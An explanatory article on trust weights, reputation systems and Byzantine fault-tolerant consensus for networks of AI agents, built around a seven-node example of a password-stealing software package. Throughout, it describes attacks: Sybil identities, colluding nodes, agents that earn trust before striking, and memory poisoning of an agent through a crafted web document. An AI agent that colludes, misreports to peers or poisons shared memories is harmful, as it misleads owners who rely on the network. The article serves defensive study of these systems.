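# Trust weights and conflicting claims in networks of independent AI agents under attack

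## What it means for independent AI agents to trust and contradict one another

A network of independent AI agents is a set of AI systems, run by different owners, that exchange claims and requests without a central authority to settle which of them is right. Each member is a node with its own data and judgement. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a program built on a language model that takes in information, keeps a memory between steps, makes plans, and acts through software tools or by messaging other agents. Most nodes are agents of this kind. A company that runs twenty agents on its own servers can inspect them all and switch off any that misbehave. Nobody can do that when the agents have separate owners, so each node has to decide how much weight to give a claim from outside and what to do when the next one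 contradicts it.

Such networks exist in 2026, mostly in early forms. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in 2025, lets agents from different vendors find one another and hand over tasks. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), over 150 organisations back it, and companies use it in supply chains and financial services. Xiong, Li and colleagues found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering and rating agents, had drawn more than 170,000 registrations by May 2026, most of them placeholders. Moltbook is a social network that people direct their own agents to join. Its agents have many owners, but a single operator runs the network, and Meta moved to buy that operator in March (Hürriyet Daily News, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents*, 2026).

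The A2A protocol specifies how agents communicate, but not whether they should believe one another. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the client sees its output but not its reasoning, memory or tools. *Agent-OSI* (2026) describes a move from trusting the platform to verifying the counterparty. This verification is hard, and checking identity is of limited help because an agent with a valid identity can still exaggerate its skills or invent its track record, as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out.

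### Seven nodes and one software package

In a constructed example, seven nodes, numbered 1 to 7, belong to seven owners, and each owner wants to know whether version 2.4 of a software package is safe to install. That version contains a hidden script that sends the machine's passwords to an outside server whenever the machine has a network connection.

| Node | What lies behind its answer | Its claim |
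|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the package on a connected machine and recorded the outgoing traffic | Unsafe |
| 2 | Ran the same test on its own connected machine | Unsafe |
| 3 | Ran the package on a machine with no network connection | Safe |
| 4 | Read a review of version 2.3 and never tested 2.4 | Safe |
| 5 | Read the source code and found the script | Unsafe |
| 6 | An attacker controls this node | Safe |
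| 7 | The same attacker controls this node | Safe |

Each node can access only its own entry in the middle column. The nodes share seven one-word claims, and because four of them are "safe", a plain majority vote would install the package.

### Trust weights and the trust matrix

A trust weight is a number that represents how much one node relies on another node's claims. It applies in one direction (node 4 may rely on node 1 without node 1 relying on node 4) and only for a certain purpose, which Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls the scope of the trust. For example, a node with a good record of translating contracts has not yet earned any trust as a judge of software.

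A trust weight is also different from the decision it informs. Jøsang gives the example of someone who refuses to climb down an old rope in a fire drill but uses it in a real fire. Their estimate of the rope's strength hasn't changed, but the alternative has become worse. Similarly, an owner might accept a 10% chance that version 2.4 is malicious on a disposable test machine but refuse the same risk on the server that runs the payroll.

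Direct trust is trust that a node bases on its own dealings with another node. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gave a simple way to compute it for file-sharing networks. Node i subtracts its bad dealings with node j from its good ones to get a score sᵢⱼ, replaces negative scores by zero, and divides by the total:

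cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₘ max(sᵢₘ, 0)

Node 4 never tested the package, so it has the most reason to use what others found. Suppose it has had six good dealings and no bad ones with node 1, three good and one bad with node 3, one good and four bad with node 7, and none with the rest. Its scores for those three nodes are 6, 2 and −3. After the division, node 4 gives node 1 a trust weight of 0.75, node 3 a weight of 0.25, and everyone else zero. Since node 1 claims "unsafe" and node 3 claims "safe", the weighted verdict is "unsafe" by 0.75 to 0.25, although a head count favors "safe" by four to three.

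Those weights form node 4's row in the trust matrix, the table of all trust weights in the network. The matrix has a row for each node that gives trust and a column for each node that receives it. Every row sums to 1, because otherwise a malicious node could give arbitrarily large scores to nodes it colludes with. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of this rule. Node 7, which has a bad record, and node 6, a complete stranger, both get zero. The weights are also only relative, so two nodes with equal weights may both be excellent or both mediocre.

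Derived trust is trust that a node takes over from what other nodes report. Node 4 has never dealt with node 2, but nodes 1 and 3 have. Kamvar and colleagues let node i ask its acquaintances and weight each reply by its trust in the one replying:

tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ cⱼₖ

If node 1 gives node 2 a weight of 0.4 and node 3 gives it 0.8, node 4's derived trust in node 2 is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Node 4 now considers a previously unknown node worth listening to, without having tested any of its claims.

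That multiplication assumes one number can measure two abilities, giving good answers and recommending others who give them. Kamvar and colleagues think a peer that is honest about files is probably honest about its ratings too. Jøsang separates the abilities into functional trust and referral trust, and lets trust pass along a chain only if its scope stays the same throughout. The distinction matters under attack because a node can gain weight by giving good answers and then use that weight to recommend its accomplices. Jøsang also asks that recommendations rest on first-hand experience. If node 1 recommends node 2 because node 3 did, and node 3 was repeating node 1, one opinion looks like two. Systems that divide each node's recommendations by their total, as in the trust matrix, can relax that rule.

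### Disagreements over an action, a fact or a context

A contradiction is a set of two or more claims that cannot all be true in the same context. Some claims only appear to contradict one another, and how nodes should handle a real contradiction depends on what they disagree about.

Suppose the owners have already rejected version 2.4 and need a common replacement, either 2.2 or 2.3, because their systems have to exchange files in one format. This is a disagreement over a joint action. Both versions work, so the only bad outcome is that some owners choose one and some the other. They can settle the matter with a vote or a simple rule such as "take the lower number".

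Whether version 2.4 sends out passwords is a question of fact, and the right answer doesn't depend on how many nodes back it, so agreement is worth much less here. A protocol could bring all seven nodes to "safe" and meet all its guarantees about reaching agreement, and the seven owners could still have their passwords stolen.

Nodes 1 and 3 differ over context. Node 1 found the package unsafe on a connected machine and node 3 found it harmless on a disconnected one, so both claims may be true once each states its conditions. Node 4, however, made a claim about version 2.4 on evidence about 2.3, and adding conditions does not make that claim true. Differences of context can also arise, even when no node is lying, because nodes attach different meanings to a word such as "safe". *Trustworthy Agent Network* lists this kind of semantic misalignment among the weaknesses of agent networks, separately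 from hostile combinations of agents.

A method that suits one kind of disagreement can do harm in another. Voting is a good way to choose between 2.2 and 2.3, but it gives the wrong answer to the password question, and with nodes 1 and 3 it discards a true claim that an owner with an offline machine could have used. Keeping both claims on record, each with its conditions, works well for nodes 1 and 3, but owners who need one common version by noon would still have to choose between the two. Weighing evidence is the right approach to the passwords, but there is no evidence to weigh between 2.2 and 2.3. If every node falls back on its own row of the trust matrix in that case, the network may split, which is the one outcome to avoid. The messages don't label the kind of disagreement, and seven one-word claims look the same in all three cases.

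### Faulty nodes and attackers

The mildest fault is a crash, in which a node simply stops sending. If node 5 crashed before answering, the others would hold six claims, four to two for "safe", and could not tell whether node 5 had failed or just had a slow connection.

An honest but mistaken node, such as node 4, follows the rules and sends every other node the same wrong claim. One such node is a minor problem, but many that make the same mistake are more serious because their agreement looks like independent confirmation. This could easily happen if several owners built their nodes on the same language model.

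A Byzantine node may behave in any way, including telling different nodes different things. The name comes from a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. Node 6 could send "safe" to nodes 3 and 4 and "unsafe" to nodes 1, 2 and 5, so that each group counts node 6 as agreeing with it. It could also give correct answers for a year before doing this. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover broken software, a hijacked machine and a malicious owner, so a defence against Byzantine nodes does not depend on guessing a motive. Byzantine nodes may also work together. Kamvar and colleagues describe malicious collectives whose members give one another high trust and everyone else low trust.

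An attacker often has an easier option than capturing two nodes. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes the Sybil attack, in which one participant creates many identities to gain influence or escape punishment. In an open network, the attacker in the example could register nodes 8 to 20 and have each answer "safe". The count would then be seventeen to three for "safe", although none of the original seven nodes had changed its claim.

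An attacker can poison a network without running a node. Poisoning means feeding false or harmful content into the data, model updates, memories or messages that nodes share. Chu describes how a crafted document, picked up in a routine web search, can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Perhaps the review that node 4 read was such a document. Node 4 would then be spreading the attacker's claim even though it is an honest node with a blameless owner and a good record. Chu also warns that a compromised agent can pass harm on through its peers' trust, in which case a high trust weight makes the harm worse.

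### Limits on faults in the whole network and among neighbours

Guarantees against Byzantine nodes come with a fault bound, the largest number of such nodes that a method can withstand. The symbol f denotes the bound for the whole network. The classical limit is fewer than one third of all nodes, so a network of seven has f = 2, just large enough to cover nodes 6 and 7. The symbol F denotes the bound among the neighbours of any one node, which are the nodes whose claims that node receives directly.

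If every node hears from every other, the proportion of Byzantine nodes among any one node's sources is close to the proportion in the whole network. But suppose a network of seven nodes has two Byzantine ones, and node 5 receives claims only from nodes 3, 6 and 7. If both Byzantine nodes are among those three, they make up two-thirds of node 5's sources, and a guarantee that assumes full contact between the nodes doesn't apply to it.

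Whether a limit F on each honest node's Byzantine neighbours holds also depends on where the attacker's nodes are, not just how many there are. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring, each node receives claims from the two nearest nodes on either side, and an attacker holds every fifth position. The attacker has 20 nodes, but every honest node has exactly one Byzantine neighbour out of four, so F = 1 holds everywhere. If the attacker instead has only two nodes, placed side by side, the honest nodes next to the pair each have two Byzantine neighbours, and F = 1 fails.

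A limit on compromised agents among each node's neighbours therefore makes sense for large, sparse networks where no node can survey the whole. But it depends on an assumption about where the attacker is, and an attacker free to choose will concentrate around one victim. Both bounds also count each agent equally, which is misleading when trust is unequal. Node 4, for example, places 0.75 of its trust in node 1, so losing that one neighbour to the attacker would change its verdict. Because the bounds count identities, an owner who can create thirteen of them in an afternoon can also break either bound without capturing any existing agent.

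### Five answers and the questions that divide them

Researchers have proposed five broad answers to the problem of conflicting claims:

- Count equal votes among known nodes, and act once a quorum, a set of nodes large enough for its agreement to settle the decision, backs the same claim.
- Weight each node by trust that begins with direct dealings and spreads through the network.
- Judge each message on its content, whoever sent it.
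- Infer which nodes are reliable from the pattern of their claims, with no prior record of their conduct.
- Merge the claims into one body of knowledge, or keep the contradiction on record together with who claimed what.

Four questions divide them:

- Can trust weights resist one owner who holds many identities?
- Do deliberation and earned trust hold up against an attacker who never gives way, or who behaves well for months before striking?
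- Do methods of combining contributions that discount outliers also stop poisoned updates, memories and messages?
- Do Byzantine guarantees, whose proofs assume that honest nodes follow the protocol exactly, still hold when the nodes are language models?

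## Equal votes among known nodes, with a limit on how many may fail

Counting equal votes comes from distributed systems, the field that studies how separate computers can act as one. Its researchers fix the list of members, give each member one vote, assume that at most f members are Byzantine, and prove what the rest can achieve whichever members those are. Nodes therefore don't need to work out which of their peers are honest. Disguising bad nodes doesn't help an attacker, because the proof already allows for the worst that f nodes could do. But the proof doesn't apply if more than f members are Byzantine, and the list has to stay closed because anyone who can add members can add votes.

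Counting votes is not enough to guarantee agreement, even with a closed list of nodes. Suppose the nodes must choose between versions 2.2 and 2.3, and their owners care more about having the same version than about which one it is. Nodes 1, 2 and 5 prefer 2.3, and nodes 3 and 4 prefer 2.2. Every node sends its vote to all the others and follows the majority. The dishonest nodes, 6 and 7, send "2.3" to nodes 1, 2 and 5, which then count five votes to two for 2.3. They send "2.2" to nodes 3 and 4, which count four votes to three for 2.2. The honest nodes end up with different versions even though they all followed the rule.

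### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduces agreement among many nodes to a problem with a single sender. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. To hold a vote, seven nodes solve this problem seven times, with each node taking one turn as commander and sending its vote as the order.

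With three generals and one traitor, the problem has no solution. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2, a traitor, claims that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

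Lamport and his co-authors warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they point to a rigorous version. They then extend the result to any number of traitors. Suppose a method existed that let 3f nodes withstand f Byzantine ones. Three generals could each simulate a third of those nodes. One traitor among the three would control at most f of the simulated nodes, which the method can handle, so the three generals would have a solution after all. Since they can't have one, the network needs at least one more node:

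n ≥ 3f + 1

Lamport and colleagues show that the limit is the same for approximate agreement, such as when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement despite one traitor if the lieutenants tell each other what order they received. The commander sends his order to all three, each lieutenant repeats what he received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants each have two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same result even if the versions conflict.

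For larger f, the lieutenants relay the relayed messages in further rounds, so the number of messages grows quickly. With seven nodes and f = 2, one node's vote takes 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. All seven votes take 1,092 messages.

### What signatures change

The traitor in the three-general story causes harm by misreporting what another general said. Digital signatures prevent this, because nobody can forge or alter a signed order without detection. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange copies and see his signature on both. They then know he is the traitor, and both apply the same fallback rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the generals can handle any number of traitors.

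Modern networks sign everything, but they still can't ignore the one-third limit, because the proof for signed messages also assumes that a lieutenant can tell when a message is missing. In practice, this requires a known limit on how long messages take. The internet has no such limit, and an attacker can slow an honest node's connection far more easily than he can capture the node.

Without a time limit on message delivery, the one-third bound applies again, even with signed messages. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that a node cannot wait for all n replies, because f nodes may never answer, so it has to act on n − f. The silent nodes may be honest ones with slow connections, so f of the replies received may come from Byzantine nodes. The honest replies must still outnumber those, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be greater than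 3f.

### Five votes out of seven

With seven nodes, of which at most f = 2 are Byzantine, a quorum is 2f + 1 = 5 nodes. Any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 nodes. At most two of those three are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and an honest node doesn't vote for two different versions in the same decision. Two quorums can therefore never approve different versions.

Five is the only quorum size that works here. Two quorums of four might share only one node, and if that were node 6, it could vote "2.2" in one and "2.3" in the other. A quorum of six would prevent this, but nodes 6 and 7 could block every decision by staying silent. The honest nodes can always form a quorum of five by themselves.

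In the split described above, nodes 3 and 4 counted four votes for 2.2. Under the quorum rule that isn't enough, so they wait. Nodes 1, 2 and 5 counted five for 2.3 and can go ahead. The nodes can no longer adopt different versions, but nodes 3 and 4 are stuck and need a way to learn what the others decided.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The protocol of Castro and Liskov, usually called PBFT, gives them one. It keeps several copies of a service in step by making all honest copies carry out the same requests in the same order. One node, the primary, proposes the order. The period during which a given node is primary is called a view. When an owner submits the request "adopt 2.3", the seven nodes handle it in three phases:

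1. Pre-prepare: the primary gives the request the next free sequence number and sends the others a signed message with that number, the current view and a digest, a short fingerprint of the request.
2. Prepare: each node checks the signatures and the view, and checks that it has not already accepted a different request under the same number. If all is well, it sends a matching message to every other node. Once a node holds the primary's proposal and 2f = 4 matching prepare messages, it knows that a quorum of five has accepted this request under this number.
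3. Commit: the node tells all the others that it holds this evidence. When it has 2f + 1 = 5 commit messages, its own included, it carries out the request as soon as it has carried out all those with lower numbers.

Each node then replies to the owner, who accepts a result once f + 1 = 3 nodes have sent it, because at least one of them is honest.

Suppose node 6 is the primary and proposes 2.2 to some nodes and 2.3 to others under the same number, while node 7 endorses both. Each version still needs endorsements from three honest nodes to reach five, and there are only five honest nodes, so at most one version can pass the prepare phase.

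The commit phase protects decisions when the primary changes. Node 1 might be the only node to have collected five endorsements for 2.3 when the primary fails. If node 1 acted at once, the next primary might have no record of the decision and give the same number to a different request. Each node therefore waits for five commit messages before acting, so that a quorum already holds the evidence. Nodes replace a primary when a timer runs out, and the role passes to the next node in numerical order. The new primary first collects reports from a quorum. That quorum shares an honest node with the quorum that committed, so the earlier decision carries over.

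The protocol is fast enough for ordinary use. In 1999 Castro and Liskov ran a file server on it that was 3% slower than a standard server with no copies. In a longer account, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), they measured results from 2% faster to 24% slower, with four and seven copies. They also added regular recovery of every node, whether or not anyone suspects it is faulty. With recovery, f limits the failures within a window that can be as short as a few minutes, rather than over the system's whole life.

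PBFT has two requirements that file servers meet more easily than AI agents. Nodes must be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. A language model that words its answer differently each time does not meet this requirement. Nodes can still use the protocol to agree on a list of votes, because counting votes is deterministic. Failures must also be independent. Castro and Liskov recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each node, and they see little benefit in replication when failures are strongly correlated, as they might be among agents that share a language model.

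### Why no protocol can promise a decision by noon

PBFT never lets honest nodes commit to different decisions as long as the fault bound holds, but it doesn't promise a decision by any particular time. No redesign could remove that weakness entirely. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that when messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node may crash. The proof holds even if no node lies, every message arrives exactly once, and the nodes only have to choose between two values.

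The proof has two steps, which the choice between 2.2 and 2.3 can illustrate. Suppose the nodes' starting votes always determined the outcome. Then there would be two sets of votes, differing in only one node's vote, where one leads to 2.2 and the other to 2.3. Now suppose that node crashes before it sends anything. The other six nodes receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption. At least one set of starting votes therefore leaves the outcome open.

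Fischer and his co-authors then show that for any message due for delivery, some order of events delivers it and still leaves both versions possible. With unlucky enough timing, the network could deliver every message and the nodes would still never decide. The underlying practical problem is that a node cannot tell a crashed peer from a slow one. If it waits for the missing vote, it may wait forever, and if it goes ahead, that vote could have changed the result.

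This result limits what a protocol can guarantee, and Fischer and colleagues say it doesn't make the problem unsolvable in practice. They suggest either more realistic assumptions about timing or protocols that finish with probability 1. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) developed the idea of more realistic timing in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. The paper covers networks whose message delays have an unknown limit, and networks whose limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards.

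Under protocols built this way, agreement may come late, but honest nodes won't commit to different versions. PBFT guarantees this however long messages take. It assumes that delays don't keep growing indefinitely only to ensure progress. If someone floods the network all morning, the seven owners may not have agreed on a version by noon, but the honest ones won't have committed to conflicting versions.

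### Weights in place of heads

Equal voting makes no use of what owners know about one another. A natural change is to give each node a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and to define a quorum as any set of nodes with more than 2/3 of the total weight. Any two quorums then share nodes with more than 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the weight. If Byzantine nodes hold less than 1/3, at least one shared node must be honest, so the argument for five out of seven still applies.

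*The weighted Byzantine Agreement Problem* gives the formal version, in which agreement remains possible even when more than a third of the nodes fail, provided their combined weight stays below one third. Under its rule for updating weights after each decision, a correct node never loses weight, and a faulty node's weight drops to zero once correct nodes with a combined weight of at least 1/4 suspect it.

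The gain depends on having put the weight in the right place. The table compares three ways to divide it among seven nodes.

| Weights | Most Byzantine nodes the network can survive | Fewest captures that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 each | 2 | 3 |
| 0.24 for three nodes, 0.07 for four | 4 (all the light ones, 0.28 together) | 2 (two heavy ones, 0.48 together) |
| 0.4 for one node, 0.1 for six | 3 (three light ones, 0.3 together) | 1 (the heavy one) |

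If node 1 holds the 0.4 in the last row, nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a combined weight of 0.7, which makes them a quorum. So do nodes 1, 5, 6 and 7. The two quorums share only node 1, so an attacker who captures it can make it back 2.2 in one and 2.3 in the other, splitting the network even though the other six nodes are honest. The attacker can also make node 1 go silent, which leaves the others with a combined weight of only 0.6, short of the two thirds they need.

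Unequal weights let a network survive more failures among low-weight nodes. They never increase the number of nodes that an attacker must capture if he can choose his targets, because the heaviest third of the nodes always holds at least a third of the weight. They can reduce that number if he knows the weights and captures the heaviest nodes first. Weighting makes sense against random faults, or when the heavy nodes are also the hardest to capture.

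### Letting each node choose its own quorum

All of this assumes that every node uses the same weights, but the trust matrix has a separate row for each node, and the rows can differ. Node 4 gave node 1 a weight of 0.75, so node 1 alone is a quorum under node 4's row. Another node might give node 2 the same weight. If nodes 1 and 2 then disagree, the nodes that rely on them will disagree too, even though no node has lied.

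In 2015, David Mazières proposed federated Byzantine agreement for a payment network called Stellar. Each node chooses for itself one or more sets of nodes, called quorum slices, whose agreement it treats as sufficient. A quorum is any set of nodes that contains at least one slice for each of its members, so every member has the agreement it requires. Equal voting among seven nodes is the special case in which each node accepts any five that include itself.

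Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 5 each name the slice {1, 2, 5}, while nodes 3 and 4 each name {3, 4}. None of these slices includes node 6 or 7, so votes from those two nodes don't affect the other five, and neither would votes from any other identities the attacker registered. But {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4} are both quorums and share no node, so they can adopt different versions. If node 4 changes its slice to {1, 3, 4}, any quorum containing node 3 or 4 must also include node 1, and therefore nodes 2 and 5, so the two groups can no longer adopt different versions.

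This repair fails if node 1 is Byzantine, because node 1 can back one version with nodes 2 and 5 and another with nodes 3 and 4. Mazières therefore requires that quorums still intersect after the Byzantine nodes are deleted from every slice. Node 4 can satisfy this by naming {1, 2, 3, 4}, which ties it to node 2 even without node 1. If node 1 instead goes silent, any node whose only slice includes it cannot make progress, so nodes normally name several alternative slices.

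No single owner controls whether quorums intersect. Even if each owner picks sensible slices, intersection depends on all their choices together and on which nodes turn out to be Byzantine. Federated agreement lets owners choose whom to rely on, but they need to know everyone else's choices to tell whether they are safe. With equal voting among known members, anyone can check the limit on failures by counting the list.

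### A weighted protocol for language models

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, applied weighted voting to language models that jointly answer users' questions. The model that receives a question becomes the leader, and the leader sets the other models' weights. The weight that leader i gives model j is

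Wᵢⱼ = αAᵢⱼ + βBᵢⱼ, with α + β = 1

where A is j's share of all the scores for answer quality and B is its share of all the scores for trustworthiness. With α = β = 0.5, a model with 20% of the quality and 10% of the trust gets a weight of 0.15. After each round the leader can revise the weights according to how the others answered and voted.

Voting has two phases. In the prepare phase, the leader sends out the question with its own answer. Each follower writes its own answer, compares the two, and votes 1 unless it rates its own higher. If the votes of 1, including the leader's, carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader combines them into a cryptographic proof. In the commit phase, the followers check the proof and confirm it. Once the confirmations also carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader records its answer on a blockchain. Followers communicate only with the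 leader, which takes far fewer messages than PBFT. A preliminary step groups the models by trust and speed and lets only one from each group vote.

Luo and colleagues got quality scores by asking 15 volunteers to rate ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on memory, everyday tasks, art, logic and code. They drew the trust values from normal distributions with a mean of 0.1 instead of measuring trust, and compared their protocol with PBFT and two other voting protocols in simulation. At an approval probability of 0.9, the other protocols already reached agreement over 98% of the time, and the new protocol improved on them by 1.2%. It also cut delays by 27% to 83%. The same volunteers then rated the final answers 20.5% higher than those of a single randomly chosen model and 8.8% higher than those of a group of models without the voting protocol. In a separate test on 20 road accidents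 with four models, the volunteers gave the chosen instructions an average score of 92.25, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models.

These numbers are weaker evidence of resistance to attack than they appear. The success rate measures how often the leader's answer passes, so a bad answer that wins enough votes counts as a success. The volunteers whose ratings set the quality weights also judged the outcome. The safety proof gives every node the same weight, 1/n, so weighting has no effect in it.

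The claim that agreement becomes more likely as trust weights become more unequal also conflicts with the paper's formula. The formula treats votes as independent of weights, so greater inequality makes success less likely whenever followers approve with a probability above two thirds. In the seven-node example, if each node approves with probability 0.9, nodes with equal weights reach five votes 97.4% of the time. If one node has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, no proposal can pass without the heavy node, and the success rate falls to about 90%. Unequal weights help only if the heavy nodes are more reliable, and these simulations assumed their trust values.

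The protocol also relies heavily on its leader, which proposes the only answer under consideration, sets the weights and counts the votes. PBFT's primary only proposes an order for clients' requests. A dishonest leader could set the weights to favour an accomplice. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, raise two further objections to designs of this kind. First, if several leaders in a row are Byzantine, the round must be repeated each time, which is slow when every node has to run a language model. Second, a mediocre answer can win because followers compare it only with their own. If seven honest models have equal votes and the leader proposes the third-best answer, it passes a two-thirds vote with the support of the leader and the four models whose answers are worse.

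### Agreement on a false claim

All of these protocols make honest nodes settle on the same value, but they don't ensure that the value is true. Lamport and colleagues illustrated this in 1982 with a missile defence system that has a faulty radar. The system's processors can all agree on what the radar reported even if the report is meaningless.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also aims to stop a few traitors from imposing a bad plan, and argues that a majority vote over the agreed values is enough. Traitors can tip such a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a choice between 2.2 and 2.3. It doesn't hold for the password question, where the honest nodes are divided three to two and the attacker's two votes are enough to make "safe" the majority. The attacker can do this while telling every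 node the same thing. PBFT would give every owner an identical and accurate record of the votes, but the majority would be wrong.

Requiring five votes for the verdict itself would narrowly prevent this. "Safe" has four votes and "unsafe" has three, so neither passes. But nodes 3 and 4 are already wrong, and if node 5 had also missed the script in the source code, "safe" would have had five votes. In general, a false claim backed by f attackers reaches a quorum of 2f + 1 only if f + 1 honest nodes make the same mistake. The fault bound doesn't count these nodes as faulty, because they follow the protocol.

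## Trust earned from experience and passed through the network

Node 4 has had good experiences with node 1 and bad ones with node 7. Giving every node an equal vote makes no use of that experience, which could also help owners who have never dealt with either node. To use it, nodes need a way to turn a record of past dealings into a number, and a way to pass that number on without giving attackers a new way to attack.

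### Counting good and bad dealings

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, rate a node that has r good dealings and s bad ones at

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The beta rating is the expected chance that the next dealing will be good, if every rate of good behaviour was equally likely at the start. Seven good dealings and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8. Node 4 would rate node 1 (six good, none bad) at 0.875, node 3 (three good, one bad) at 0.67 and node 7 (one good, four bad) at 0.29. Node 6, a stranger, gets 0.5, so the beta rating distinguishes a stranger from a bad peer, which the trust matrix does not.

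Two owners can pool their experience by adding their counts. If node 5 has had one good dealing with node 3 and five bad ones, the owners' combined counts are four good and six bad, and node 3's rating falls to 5/12 = 0.42. The sum is valid only if no dealing is counted twice.

A node's behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before they add each new dealing. A node with 20 good dealings followed by 5 bad ones has a rating of 0.78 with a factor of 1, which forgets nothing, but 0.38 with a factor of 0.8. Forgetting also helps offenders recover, and with the lower factor five more good dealings would raise this node's rating to 0.70. It limits honest nodes too, because with a factor of 0.8 their ratings can't exceed 0.86, however many good dealings they have.

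The formula doesn't include what was at stake in each dealing. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. One remedy is to give valuable dealings more weight, so that an agent can't earn enough trust for one large fraud by doing a hundred trivial favours.

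### How EigenTrust spreads trust

EigenTrust, the method of Kamvar and colleagues, starts with the two steps described earlier, in which each node divides its trust among its contacts and then asks them about others. It then continues to the contacts' contacts, and so on. If C is the trust matrix and cᵢ is node i's row, one round of asking gives Cᵀcᵢ, and each further round multiplies by Cᵀ again. Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so that each node collects the trust others place in it. After enough rounds, every node arrives at the same list of scores, t, provided that chains of trust connect all the nodes and the scores don't repeat in a fixed cycle.

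In a network of three nodes, A gives B a trust weight of 0.8 and C 0.2. B gives A and C 0.5 each, and C trusts only A. If all three start with equal scores, A's next score is half of B's plus all of C's, or 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.5. The scores develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
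| 3 | 0.433 | 0.293 | 0.273 |
| Limit | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Kamvar and colleagues explain the limit with a random walk. A visitor moves from node to node, choosing each next stop according to the current node's trust weights, and a node's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. A group of nodes that trust only one another is a trap for this visitor. EigenTrust therefore adds pre-trusted nodes, such as the network's founders:

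t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here p divides a fixed amount of trust among the pre-trusted nodes, and a is the probability that the visitor jumps back to one of them at each step. With a = 0.1 and A as the only pre-trusted node, the scores become 0.450, 0.324 and 0.227, which is a small change because this network has no trap.

If two new nodes, D and E, trust only each other and B mistakenly moves 0.1 of its trust from C to D, then with a = 0 the visitor eventually steps from B to D and never returns. D and E end up with all the trust in the network. With a = 0.1, their share is 23%. Raising a to 0.3 cuts it to about 7%, but A alone then holds half of all trust. The larger a is, the more the scores reflect the original choice of pre-trusted nodes and the less they reflect experience.

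A node could lie about its own score, so other nodes, called score managers, compute it. EigenTrust assigns several score managers to each node using a hash function, a formula that scrambles the node's identifier into an unpredictable number. If their results differ, EigenTrust uses the majority result. In a simulated network of 1,000 nodes, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

### Simulated attacks on EigenTrust

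Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated file-sharing network, mostly with 63 good nodes, three of them pre-trusted. The attackers connected to the best-connected nodes and tried to spread fake files. Good nodes sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. When attackers made up 40% of the network and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without trust scores and about 10% with them. The improvement depended on the pre-trusted nodes. Without them, the attackers raised their scores considerably by vouching for one another.

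Attackers did better when they earned some trust first. In a network of 53 good nodes and 20 attackers, the attackers did the most damage by sending genuine files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake. They needed fewer genuine uploads when they split into two groups. The "spies" sent only genuine files and gave all their trust to the second group, which sent only fakes. This way, 5,000 fake downloads took about 400 genuine uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker sent both. Attackers who can create identities for free can also swamp the 10% of downloads that EigenTrust reserves for nodes with no score.

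EigenTrust cannot deal with a node that sends a virus once in every hundred files, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. Such a node's beta rating would be 0.98. They considered this tolerable on networks where people mostly swapped music and films, since a fake song wastes only a few minutes of the listener's time. But a single installation of version 2.4 is enough for the seven owners to lose their passwords.

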